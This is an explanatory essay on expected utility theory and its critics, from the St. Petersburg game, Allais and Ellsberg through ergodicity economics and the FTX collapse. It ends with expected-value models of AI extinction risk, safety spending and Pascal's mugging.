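Someone who follows expected utility as advice will sometimes take a bet that probably loses, because the prize is large enough to make up for the odds. They already expected to lose that bet, so critics of the rule need better evidence than a bad result. Critics have looked for it in cases where the advice seems absurd and in choices that lead to a certain loss.

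### The St. Petersburg game

The oldest of these cases is a game that Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1713. In its modern form, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The expected prize is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which has no limit. Someone who maximizes expected money should pay any price to play, even though three players in four win $4 or less.

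The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces the standard answer to a 1728 letter from the mathematician Gabriel Cramer, who argued that sensible people value money for the use they can make of it. Daniel Bernoulli independently reached the same idea and proposed that each extra coin adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. The game is then worth only $4 if we ignore the player's existing wealth.

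Bernoulli (1954), in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, a translation of his Latin paper of 1738, imagines a poor man whose lottery ticket has an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. He thinks the poor man would be wise to sell it for 9,000 ducats, and a rich man would be wise to buy it at that price. He therefore rejects the old rule, which values a gamble by its average payout in money. He still multiplies by probabilities and adds up the results, but he averages the utility of the outcomes instead of the money.

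The old rule had no place for a value separate from money, so adding utility changed the rule's structure rather than correcting a number in it. The new rule still averaged over outcomes, and it gave better advice. In another of Bernoulli's examples, a merchant is waiting for goods worth 10,000 rubles, and five ships in 100 are lost on the route. Insurance costs 800 rubles, which is 300 more than the expected loss. With logarithmic utility, the merchant should buy it if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles, and an insurer should sell it if he owns more than about 14,243. Maximizing expected money can't explain why both would agree.

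In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out that this repair doesn't work for every version of the game. If utility can grow without limit as money increases, someone can redesign the game so that the prizes double in *utility* at each step, which makes the expected utility infinite again. One response is to put a ceiling on utility, which the best-known axioms for expected utility already imply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. Another is to reject the expected utility rule for such cases.

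### Allais's choices

In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that no utility function for money can explain. They are easiest to follow as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, one of which the chooser draws at random:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
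| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain. They also prefer D to C, because a 10% chance of $5 million seems better than an 11% chance of $1 million. If u is the utility of each prize in millions, preferring A to B requires

0.11 × u(1) > 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0)

and preferring D to C requires exactly the opposite.

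These choices break the *independence* axiom, which requires that if two options give the same result in some cases, that result should not affect the choice between them. A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. Without that column, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D.

The American statistician Leonard Savage built his version of expected utility theory on a closely related axiom. He first chose as most people do, but when he arranged the prizes by ticket number, as in the table, he saw that his choices conflicted. He decided that preferring D had been a mistake and switched to C.

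The table gave Savage a reason that he found more convincing than his first reaction, much as someone might stop trusting an optical illusion after using a ruler, so he was not simply protecting his theory. But logic shows only that the choices conflict with the axiom, not which of them to reject. Allais was more confident of the choices, and he concluded that the axiom was wrong.

A defender can try to keep both by counting disappointment as part of the outcome, and disappointment might explain some people's choices. To remove it, suppose the money goes to a charity and the chooser never learns how much the charity received. Anyone who still prefers A and D has to defend a rule other than expected utility.

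### Giving bad outcomes more weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed such a rule, *risk-weighted expected utility*. For three outcomes ranked from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃, the value of an option is

u₁ + r(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃) × (u₃ − u₂)

where P₂ is the chance of getting at least the middle outcome and P₃ is the chance of getting the best one. The function r describes how much an improvement counts when it is less than certain. If r(p) = p, the formula is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with a 50% chance gets a weight of only 25%, so the chooser is more cautious.

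Suppose that the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2:

| Option | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| B | 1.09 | 0.990 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.020 |

The risk-weighted rule recommends A and D, the options most people choose. Buchak argues that how much someone values money is a separate question from how much risk they will accept to get it. Expected utility theory has to represent both with one curve. Her rule can fit more patterns of choice, which would be a weakness in a theory meant to predict behaviour. That flexibility matters less in a theory of advice if reasonable people may differ over risk.

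### Arguments from sure loss

Defenders of independence reply that people who violate it can end up losing money for certain. Buchak's formula, with the numbers above, shows how:

1. The chooser holds option B and pays $1,000 to exchange it for A.
2. Someone draws the ticket and announces only whether its number is above 11.
3. If it is, the chooser gets $1 million. B would have paid the same, so the $1,000 was wasted.
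4. If it isn't, the chooser now has a certain million, but B would offer a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The formula values that chance at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, against 1 for the million. The chooser pays another $1,000 to change back.

The chooser has either lost $1,000 or returned to B and lost $2,000. The same trick works with C and D on someone who would prefer the certain million at step 4.

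This is much better evidence than an unlucky bet, because the loss doesn't depend on which ticket comes up. But the loss requires more than a violation of independence. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond showed that independence follows if people carry out their plans and, at each stage, consider only what can still happen. A critic of independence can reject either assumption.

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended *resolute choice*, which means making the best overall plan and sticking to it. A resolute chooser would keep A after the announcement and so avoid paying twice. But because of a plan they made when more outcomes were possible, they would turn down a gamble they would now prefer. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts the second exchange and refuses the first. That avoids the certain loss, but the same person would pay $1,000 to have someone lock them into A, while a resolute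 chooser would keep A without paying.

So sure-loss arguments face a form of Duhem's problem, because they don't settle which commitment to give up. 

### Ellsberg's urn

The choices Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961 challenge the use of a single probability for each event. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather win $100 for drawing red than for drawing black. They would also rather win it for "black or yellow" than for "red or yellow".

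If red is more probable than black, black has a probability below 1/3. If "black or yellow" is more probable than "red or yellow", black must be more probable than red. No single set of probabilities meets both conditions. The choices also violate the independence axiom, because a yellow ball pays the same under both options in each pair.

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published axioms for a more cautious rule, *maxmin expected utility*. The chooser considers a set of possible probabilities and judges each bet by the lowest expected utility in that set. It is the same idea as judging an act by the worst model on a list. If utility is proportional to money, the bets are worth:

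| Winning colour | Any mix possible | Between 20 and 40 black balls |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $33 | $33 |
| Black | $0 | $22 |
| Red or yellow | $33 | $56 |
| Black or yellow | $67 | $67 |

Both sets of probabilities produce the usual choices, but the rule's caution depends on which set the chooser allows. Adopting the rule therefore changes an input as well as the decision rule.

The statistician Howard Raiffa had already given a good reason to doubt that caution. Someone who is free to bet on either black or yellow can flip a fair coin to decide which. The chance of winning is then 1/3 whatever the mix, so betting on the unknown colours this way is no worse than betting on red. Randomizing therefore removes part of the danger, though it doesn't help someone who can bet only on black.

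Maxmin choosers can also pay twice for nothing. Suppose they hold the bet on "red or yellow" and pay $1 to exchange it for "black or yellow". If they then learn that the ball isn't yellow, they have a bet on black and would pay to exchange it for a bet on red, which is what their original bet would have become. As with Allais's choices, they can avoid this loss by sticking to their plan.

### Bets that will probably lose

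Sure losses and judgements about cases can both count against a rule, but a single bad outcome can't unless the rule implied that it wouldn't happen. Carlsmith (2022), in *On expected utility*, considers a choice between saving one life for certain and taking a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The gamble saves ten lives on average, so expected utility theory recommends it if every life counts equally, even though it saves nobody 99 times in 100.

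A common defence of maximising expected utility is that it wins in the long run. Carlsmith finds this insufficient, because some choices come only once, and repeated attempts can all fail for the same reason. If there is a 5% chance that an asteroid is heading for Earth, there is a 95% chance that everyone working to deflect it is working on a danger that doesn't exist. Carlsmith thinks the stronger case for the rule comes from its axioms. If that is right, neither a good record nor a single failure can show whether the rule is correct.

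The companion essay *On expected utility, part 2* tries to make such bets more acceptable by building them from less risky ones. Someone might prefer an even chance of saving five people to saving one for certain, and an even chance of saving 15 to saving five for certain. It would then be odd for them to prefer saving one for certain to a 25% chance of saving 15, because that chance is just the two gambles in a row. The argument is persuasive for a few steps, but with enough steps and no upper limit on utility, it leads to staking everything on a tiny chance, as the essay acknowledges.

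Losses can still be evidence about the inputs. If someone loses all of 1,000 independent bets that were each estimated to have a 1% chance of winning, they should doubt the estimate long before they doubt the expected utility rule. If the estimate were right, the chance of losing every bet would be about one in 23,000.

### A bet that grows on average and shrinks in practice

The physicist Ole Peters argues that the mistake is in the averaging itself. In his best-known example, a player's wealth rises by 50% if a fair coin lands heads and falls by 40% if it lands tails. The average result is a gain of 5% per round. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% per round. Starting with $100:

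| Rounds | Average wealth | Median wealth | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110 | $90 | 25% |
| 10 | $163 | $59 | 38% |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 | 14% |

A few very lucky players account for the high average. A quantity is *ergodic* if its average over many parallel cases equals its average over time for one case, and wealth in this game is not ergodic. Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, accuses economics of assuming at its foundations that the two averages are always equal, which he calls "a pernicious error". He says expected utility theory averages over copies of a person in parallel universes, while a real person lives through one sequence of results.

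He proposes maximizing the growth rate of wealth over time instead. When bets multiply wealth, that means maximizing the average change in the logarithm of wealth, which is −0.053 per round for this coin. When bets add or subtract fixed sums, it means maximizing the average change in money. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), which Peters wrote with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, claims that this approach resolves the fundamental problem of decision theory.

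Bernoulli's logarithmic utility already gives the same advice about the coin. Peters accepts the mathematical match, and *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) extends it to other kinds of growth. He thinks his version is better because it derives the logarithm from how wealth changes rather than from psychology. Participants in a discussion group on his work suspected that the argument was circular. Their *Meetup Notes* point out that he gets logarithmic utility by assuming that people should maximize growth.

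Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) argue in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* that expected utility theory does not assume ergodicity. The theory ranks probability distributions, including those for a choice that one person makes only once. Nobody has to receive the average outcome, just as a walker who takes an umbrella never experiences an average of rain and sunshine. Their argument seems right. The theory can treat 100 rounds of the coin game as one choice over final wealth, and the choice it ranks highest then depends on the utility of that wealth.

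They also give an example in which maximizing growth is bad advice. Someone with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of two processes. The first divides their wealth by 1,000 every round, which leaves them with almost nothing. The second multiplies it by ten with a probability of 99.99%, and otherwise divides it by 10^200,000. That possible division gives the second process the lower average growth rate, but nearly everyone would choose it because it has a better than 99.9% chance of producing $10 million.

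The example also counts against logarithmic utility, which ranks the two processes in the same way. But an expected utility theorist can change the utility function, for instance by deciding that having a trillionth of a cent is no worse than having a cent. Someone committed to maximizing growth cannot make such a change.

Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, compares the two approaches for an investor dividing money between shares and a safe asset. If μ is the expected return on shares, r the safe return, σ the volatility and γ the investor's dislike of risk, the best share of wealth to put in shares is

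(μ − r) / (γσ²)

Maximizing growth gives the same formula with γ fixed at 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility. With returns of 7% and 1% and a volatility of 20%, everyone should then borrow to hold 150% of their wealth in shares. Under expected utility theory, an investor with a γ of 1 should do the same, but one with a γ of 3 should hold only 50%. It is hard to see why a retired person who can't bear a large loss should hold 150%.

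Toda's title is too strong, because Peters's approach makes some testable predictions. Peters describes an experiment in Copenhagen in which the same people made 312 choices between bets with fixed stakes and 312 between bets that multiplied their wealth. They were more cautious with the second kind, as he would expect. Doctor and colleagues object that only ten randomly chosen rounds from each set counted towards the payment, and that the multiplying bets were harder to understand. Even a flawless result would not settle how people should choose, because it would only show how they do.

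Matthew Ford and John Kay are more measured in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2023). They describe Peters's programme as traditional growth optimization with a new metaphysical justification. Peters and his colleagues replied that Ford and Kay had misunderstood the theory.

Peters is right that average wealth is a poor guide for most people who have to reinvest what they win. The usual remedy is to bet less. A player with logarithmic utility who can choose the stake should risk a quarter of their wealth on each toss, which turns the typical loss of 5% into a typical gain of 0.6%. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that AI agents trained on the game with a common method did not learn to bet less. They lost less than an agent that always staked everything, but they still lost money. The training had rewarded the average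 return, so rewarding growth instead might fix the problem.

### Double or nothing at 51%

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was willing to go much further than Peters's player. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said, with some caveats, that he would play, and that he would keep playing. For someone who stakes everything each time, the results are:

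| Rounds | Expected value (start = 1) | Chance of survival | Value if it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% | 2 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 3.5% | 32 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.12% | 1,024 |

Ten rounds raise the expected value by 22%, but all of that value lies in about one history out of 840.

If the stake is money, Bernoulli's repair, logarithmic utility, is enough. It recommends staking only 2% of one's wealth at these odds, and Bernoulli wrote that a man who risks his entire fortune is a simpleton, however large the possible gain. Bankman-Fried had said his own utility was close to linear, because he intended to give his money away and a second billion could help as many people as the first. That is reasonable for a small donor, whose gifts barely affect how much good the next dollar can do, but less so for one rich enough to fund a charity's best projects and then have to look for worse ones.

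If the stake is the world, the answer depends on what "doubling" means. A world with twice as many people might be less than twice as good. But if the prize doubles the world's *utility*, it already accounts for any diminishing returns, as in Menger's version of the St. Petersburg game. Defenders of the bet say that people reject it because they fail to imagine how good such a world would have to be.

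A ceiling on utility would eventually stop the game, though perhaps too late. If the present world is worth 10 and the best possible world 100, three wins bring its value to 80, and no prize can double it again. The world has only a 13% chance of surviving those three rounds. Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² rejects even the first round, because it requires a prize nearly four times as good as the present world.

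Maximizing growth also rejects the bet, because losing everything makes the average growth rate infinitely negative. But it would still reject the bet if the chance of destruction were one in a trillion, and that standard would rule out many ordinary activities. The strongest case against Bankman-Fried's answer is the judgement that a 49% chance of destroying everyone is too great a risk for this prize. Someone who holds that view after considering the alternatives has a reason to reject either unbounded utility or the rule of maximizing expected utility, even if nobody has lost the bet.

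### What the collapse of FTX shows

FTX failed in November 2022, after Bankman-Fried secretly used billions of dollars of customers' money to support his trading firm, Alameda Research. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. Many people linked the collapse to his views on risk, but they disagreed about what had gone wrong.

Suppose that a founder can either admit to heavy losses and keep $5 billion to give away, or use customers' deposits, which will leave $20 billion to give away if the plan works and nothing if it fails. In a second version, which includes harm to others, failure also costs customers $8 billion and sets back the founder's causes by the equivalent of $10 billion.

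| How the founder decides | Chance of success needed to go ahead |
|---|---|
| Linear utility, counting only the founder's donations | 25% |
| Square-root utility, counting only those donations | 50% |
| Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² and linear utility | 50% |
| Linear utility, including the harm to others | 61% |
| A prohibition on fraud | None is high enough |

The second and third rows give the same threshold, although one changes the utilities and the other changes the rule, so we can't tell from this choice which repair is right. Adding the harm to others makes the largest difference, and it keeps both linear utility and the rule.

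The founder's estimate of success matters too. Someone who was 95% sure of getting away with the fraud would go ahead under every calculation in the table, so overconfidence would be enough to explain the decision. Some commentators think Bankman-Fried did feel invincible, and that his talk about coin flips had little to do with the decision. They say no sensible estimate could have made the fraud look worthwhile, so expected utility theory never recommended it.

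That defence only partly succeeds. With reasonable inputs, the theory would probably have advised against the fraud. But it doesn't forbid fraud as such, and will recommend it to anyone whose probabilities and utilities favour it enough. People who want a firm prohibition have to add one, either by limiting which acts they consider or by putting an extreme penalty in the utilities. An extreme penalty could also rule out honest acts that have a tiny chance of turning into fraud.

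We don't know what probabilities Bankman-Fried had in mind, or whether he calculated at all. His stated views make it more plausible that he accepted risks others would have refused. They don't show that he would have acted differently if he had held a different theory, because a person who wants to take a risk can often find a theory to justify it.

The collapse might count instead against the *habit* of making decisions by explicit calculation. A rule can be correct and still be dangerous to use if people tend to enter numbers that favour what they already want to do. Following ordinary norms, such as not spending other people's deposits, might then produce better results even by the standards of expected utility. Losses are relevant to this prediction because it is about how people behave, but one notorious bankruptcy is a poor test of it. It leaves out the people who calculated carefully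 and avoided disaster, and those who followed convention and still met with one.

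## Expected-value calculations about preventing an AI catastrophe

After FTX collapsed, people could argue about its founder's reasoning. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to revise the model that had made the risk look acceptable. We would also learn little about the risk from surviving. If one forecaster puts the chance of extinction this century at 10% and another at 1%, a century without extinction favours the second forecast by only 1.1 to one (0.99/0.90).

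Analysts therefore have to find a model's faults before the event it describes. They can test its earlier predictions and look for near misses, as Feynman did with the shuttle's engines. They can also run sensitivity tests, or ask whether the model would give absurd advice in another case. Much of the debate about the value of preventing extinction relies on these last two methods, because they need no new data.

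### Thorstad's model

It seems obvious that preventing extinction is worth more if extinction is more likely. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that this is false in the simplest model, which he takes from Toby Ord. Suppose that each century of human life is worth *v*, that the chance of extinction is *r* in every century, and that nothing after extinction has any value. The expected value of the future is then

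v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

Surviving this century is worth *v*/*r*, counting the century itself and everything expected to follow. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *fr*, so it is worth *fr* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*, regardless of *r*.

For example, if the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving, and survival is worth 5*v*. If the risk is 1%, the same proportional cut adds a tenth of a percentage point, but survival is worth 100*v*. Both cuts are worth 0.1*v*, a tenth of the value of one century. But a cut of a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high, because another catastrophe will probably follow soon.

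The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose that the risk stays at 20% per century for a while and then falls permanently. Thorstad calls this the *time of perils* hypothesis. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth the following number of centuries:

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (it never falls) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
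| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

People argue most about the present risk, but the assumption that the risk will later fall matters much more. If the danger lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01%, lowering the estimate of present risk from 20% to 2% reduces the value of the cut in risk from 160 centuries to about 20. Assuming instead that the risk never falls reduces the value from 160 centuries to 0.1. This second change alters the model's structure, because the simple model does not include a separate later risk.

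How long the danger lasts matters because people have to survive all of it. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first person should spend a lot to survive today, but the second has less reason to, because they will almost certainly die later in the year anyway.

Other changes help less if the risk is high. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, the cut is worth half a century at a 20% risk per century and 50 centuries at 0.2%. Even an action that lowered the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of a century at a 20% risk.

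Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough. A 2020 economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner provides one argument that it will. In the model, consumption creates risk and spending on safety reduces it. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that most of the risks people fear come from new technology, not consumption, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous. For example, equipment that deflects asteroids could also steer one towards the Earth. He leaves aside the argument that matters most for AI, that a well-controlled superintelligence might end the danger by managing the other risks.

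### Three disputed calculations

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies this reasoning to published estimates. Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that if the Earth can support 10^16 future lives, reducing the risk of extinction by one-millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad replies that this treats the risk over the next billion years as a single number. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need a risk below two in a million per century, so making only this century safer does not secure all those lives.

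His second objection is that analysts who study one danger often ignore the others. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years. Using one of their three estimates of how likely such a catastrophe is, Thorstad gets these costs:

| Assumption | Cost per year of life gained |
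|---|---|
| No other risks | $18 to $50 |
| Total extinction risk of 20% per century | $7,100 to $20,000 |
| The same, and the money helps only this century | $35,000 to $100,000 |

Thorstad puts the cost for the best global health charities at about $100. Ignoring other dangers matters mainly if those dangers are large. If the total risk were 1% per century, the cost in the second row would still be $18 to $50.

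The third objection is that these calculations may overestimate how many people will live. Some assume that the population will stay near the largest number the Earth can support, but birth rates are falling in most countries. If they settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. That projection is far from certain, because it extends current trends for centuries and doesn't include digital minds. Still, it shows that the usual figures are estimates of how many people could live rather than how many probably will.

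### Whether a small chance of safety is enough

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies in *Rule high stakes in, not out* that the time of perils hypothesis doesn't have to be probable. Suppose someone gives a 99% chance to the model with constant risk, in which the cut is worth 0.1 centuries, and a 1% chance to the time of perils model, in which it is worth 160. The expected value is about 1.7 centuries, and 1.6 of those come from the time of perils model.

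Thorstad answers in *Epistemics (Part 10)* that even a 1% probability needs an argument. The hypothesis combines several claims, including that the risk is very high now, that it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a million years. Anyone can also invent vastly good or bad futures. Thorstad imagines a dictator named Carol who tortures everyone for a very long time, and he sees no reason to give such stories a 1% chance merely because they are possible.

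Chappell is right about the arithmetic, and calling the evidence for the hypothesis inconclusive does not refute him. In this example, a probability of one in 1,600 is enough to double the value of the cut. But as Thorstad points out, the argument then depends on whether the probability is above that level, which the arithmetic cannot show.

The risk may not have to fall suddenly, either. A commenter on Chappell's post first objected that a very long future requires implausibly low risks, then withdrew the objection. If the chance of extinction in the *N*th century is about 1/*N* for those who reach it, the expected length of the future has no limit, but it grows very slowly as more centuries are counted. Suppose the risk is 20% this century, one in six in the next, one in seven after that, and so on. Over a billion years, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth only about 1.5 centuries.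 If the value of each century also grows in proportion to its number, the cut is worth about a million. A gradual decline in risk therefore produces enormous values only if the value of each century also grows.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* objects more specifically to assuming that the risk from AI is the same in every century. An asteroid could strike in any century, but humanity may face the transition to superintelligence only once. If people survive it, or superintelligence turns out to be impossible, that risk should not recur in every later century. This objection is a good one, though superintelligence might leave some lasting danger.

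The post also points out that nobody knows the yearly chance of extinction. If it is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01%, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18%, but a model that used the average rate would give 0.4%. Uncertainty about the rate doesn't raise the value of a proportional cut in total risk, which is *fv* at every constant rate. It does raise the value of removing a fixed amount of risk, because that is worth most if the other dangers are small.

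### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction the benefits of AI would justify. His answer depends mainly on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. He values a year of life in the United States at six times a year's consumption. With logarithmic utility (a γ of 1), people should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With a γ of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk. If the risk is 2% per year, they should never start, even with logarithmic utility.

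His second model treats extinction as a single risk at the moment people adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the highest risk worth taking:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and 200-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite wealth adds little in the lower rows because the utility of a year has a ceiling. With γ = 2 and Jones's numbers, that utility is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption relative to today's. A year is worth 6 now and can never be worth more than 7. The ceiling doesn't limit the value of longer lives, because they add years instead of making each year richer.

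Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In one version with infinite consumption and a γ of 3, it lowers the risk to 0.9% if AI doesn't extend life, but raises it to 91% if AI halves the death rate, because all later generations would live longer too.

Jones says he made up the yearly risks of 1% and 2% for illustration. He also assumes that a 10% chance of everyone dying is no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, although many would disagree. His model leaves out the option of delaying AI while researchers make it safer. *'The AI Dilemma'*, which extends his paper, does consider pauses, but its author later found that the code had missed the best answer in some cases. The corrected version recommends pausing in cases where the original did not. Readers can find an error like that by checking the code, but not by waiting to see what happens to humanity.

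### How much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that AI will arrive and asks what safety is worth to people already alive. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. The argument gives no weight to future generations, so it avoids the dispute about the distant future.

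The value of safety work also depends on how much risk it removes. Jones's main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, half of which can be eliminated. It also assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of this avoidable risk. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. If the initial risk is 0.5% instead of 1%, the best policy is to spend 8.3%.

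A rougher calculation in the same paper gives only 1.8%, mainly because it assumes that spending has a much weaker effect. In this calculation, a 1% increase in spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level, compared with about 0.275% in the main case. The result is 0.01 × 1% × 180, where 180 is the value of a life in years of consumption. Nobody has measured how much spending on AI safety research lowers the risk.

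Jones also ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, usually because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. The average depends on the ranges he chose. The result is still a good reason to find out what safety spending achieves, since plausible answers can justify either a very large budget or none.

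### Bostrom on timing

Bostrom's 2026 working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also considers people alive today, but it recommends accepting much higher risks. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and extend this to 1,400 years. That is roughly what they could expect if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Developing superintelligence then raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

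That comparison is between developing superintelligence now and never developing it. Delay may be better if it makes the technology safer. In a simplified version, suppose that 1% of people die each year while they wait, and that developing superintelligence now has a 20% chance of killing everyone. Waiting a year saves lives on balance if it lowers that risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. For many values of the inputs, Bostrom recommends reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

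The 97% figure depends on two assumptions that a better estimate of AI risk would not change. Bostrom leaves out everyone not yet born, and he assumes that superintelligence, if it goes well, will greatly extend life. Jones's limits of 25% to 30% come from a model in which lives only double in length. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than the deaths it causes should reject both figures, even if the inputs are measured carefully.

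### Weitzman's infinite loss

Some calculations have no finite answer. The economist Martin Weitzman published an example from climate economics in 2009 as the *dismal theorem*. He assumed that people's utility falls without limit as their consumption approaches zero, and that scientists have too little data to know how widely the possible outcomes vary. Averaging over that uncertainty turns a bell curve into a t distribution, whose fatter tails make extreme outcomes much more likely. The expected loss from climate change then becomes infinite.

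Suppose, for example, that utility is −1/*c* and that there is a 1 in 100 chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, a 1 in 400 chance that it falls to a hundredth, a 1 in 900 chance that it falls to a thousandth, and so on. Each step is less likely than the one before but about ten times as bad. If the analyst stops counting at a thousandth of today's consumption, the expected loss is about 1.4 units. The loss is about 325 units if the analyst stops at a millionth, and it keeps growing with each further step, so the answer depends almost entirely on where the analyst stops.

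William Nordhaus, who developed a leading economic model of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only if the tails are fat enough and the loss of utility grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. He thought the second condition led to absurd policies, because a society that met it would pay almost anything to avoid the smallest chance of ruin from any cause. People don't value their own safety that way. If utility has a lower limit, the expected loss is finite.

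Nordhaus was right that the infinite result came from the assumptions, not from the climate, but that doesn't make the tail unimportant. Weitzman accepted that a real calculation needs some limit. His main point was that the result can depend heavily on that limit, and nobody knows how to set it.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

Arguments about extinction can diverge in the other direction, because the possible gain has no obvious limit. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, gives a 0.01% chance to an estimate that 10^52 people could live in the future. On that basis, reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10^20 would save 10^28 lives on average. Thorstad's corrections might remove a few zeros, but the number would still be enormous. In the problem philosophers call *Pascal's mugging*, the same reasoning implies that you should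 give your wallet to a stranger who promises to save enough lives, as long as you think there is some tiny chance that the promise is true.

One repair is to assign lower probabilities to larger promises. If a promise to save ten times as many lives is at least ten times less likely to be true, the stranger gains nothing by raising the offer. This is sensible for strangers' promises, since liars can name any number. But the rule has to hold exactly and in every case. If someone gives even a one-in-a-million chance to a theory in which the probabilities fall more slowly, that theory will dominate the calculation. A strict rule would also make people ignore good evidence. If they start by giving a future of 10^50 lives a probability of one in 10^50, almost no discovery could persuade them that it was likely.

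Another repair is to cap utility. Suppose the utility of saving *n* lives is n/(n + 10 billion), which never exceeds 1. Saving a trillion lives is then worth 0.99, so no promise can be worth much more. But someone with this utility who could save a trillion lives for certain would reject a 99% chance of saving 10^50 lives if the other 1% meant saving none. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas call this kind of caution *timidity* and show how hard it is to avoid.

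In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, and then keeps offering exchanges that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of surviving. Someone who prefers the first ticket to the last must either reject an exchange that looks excellent or accept that a series of improvements can lead to something worse.

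Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defence of Fanaticism*, raises another objection to a ceiling on utility. If utility depends on the total value in the world, the value of saving more lives depends on how much good already exists. A choice about AI safety could then depend on how happy people were in an ancient civilization, even though nothing we do can affect that. Wilkinson concludes that accepting bets on tiny chances may be less strange than the alternatives. The objection is weaker if the ceiling applies only to the difference a person's own actions make, though that rule has its own difficulties.

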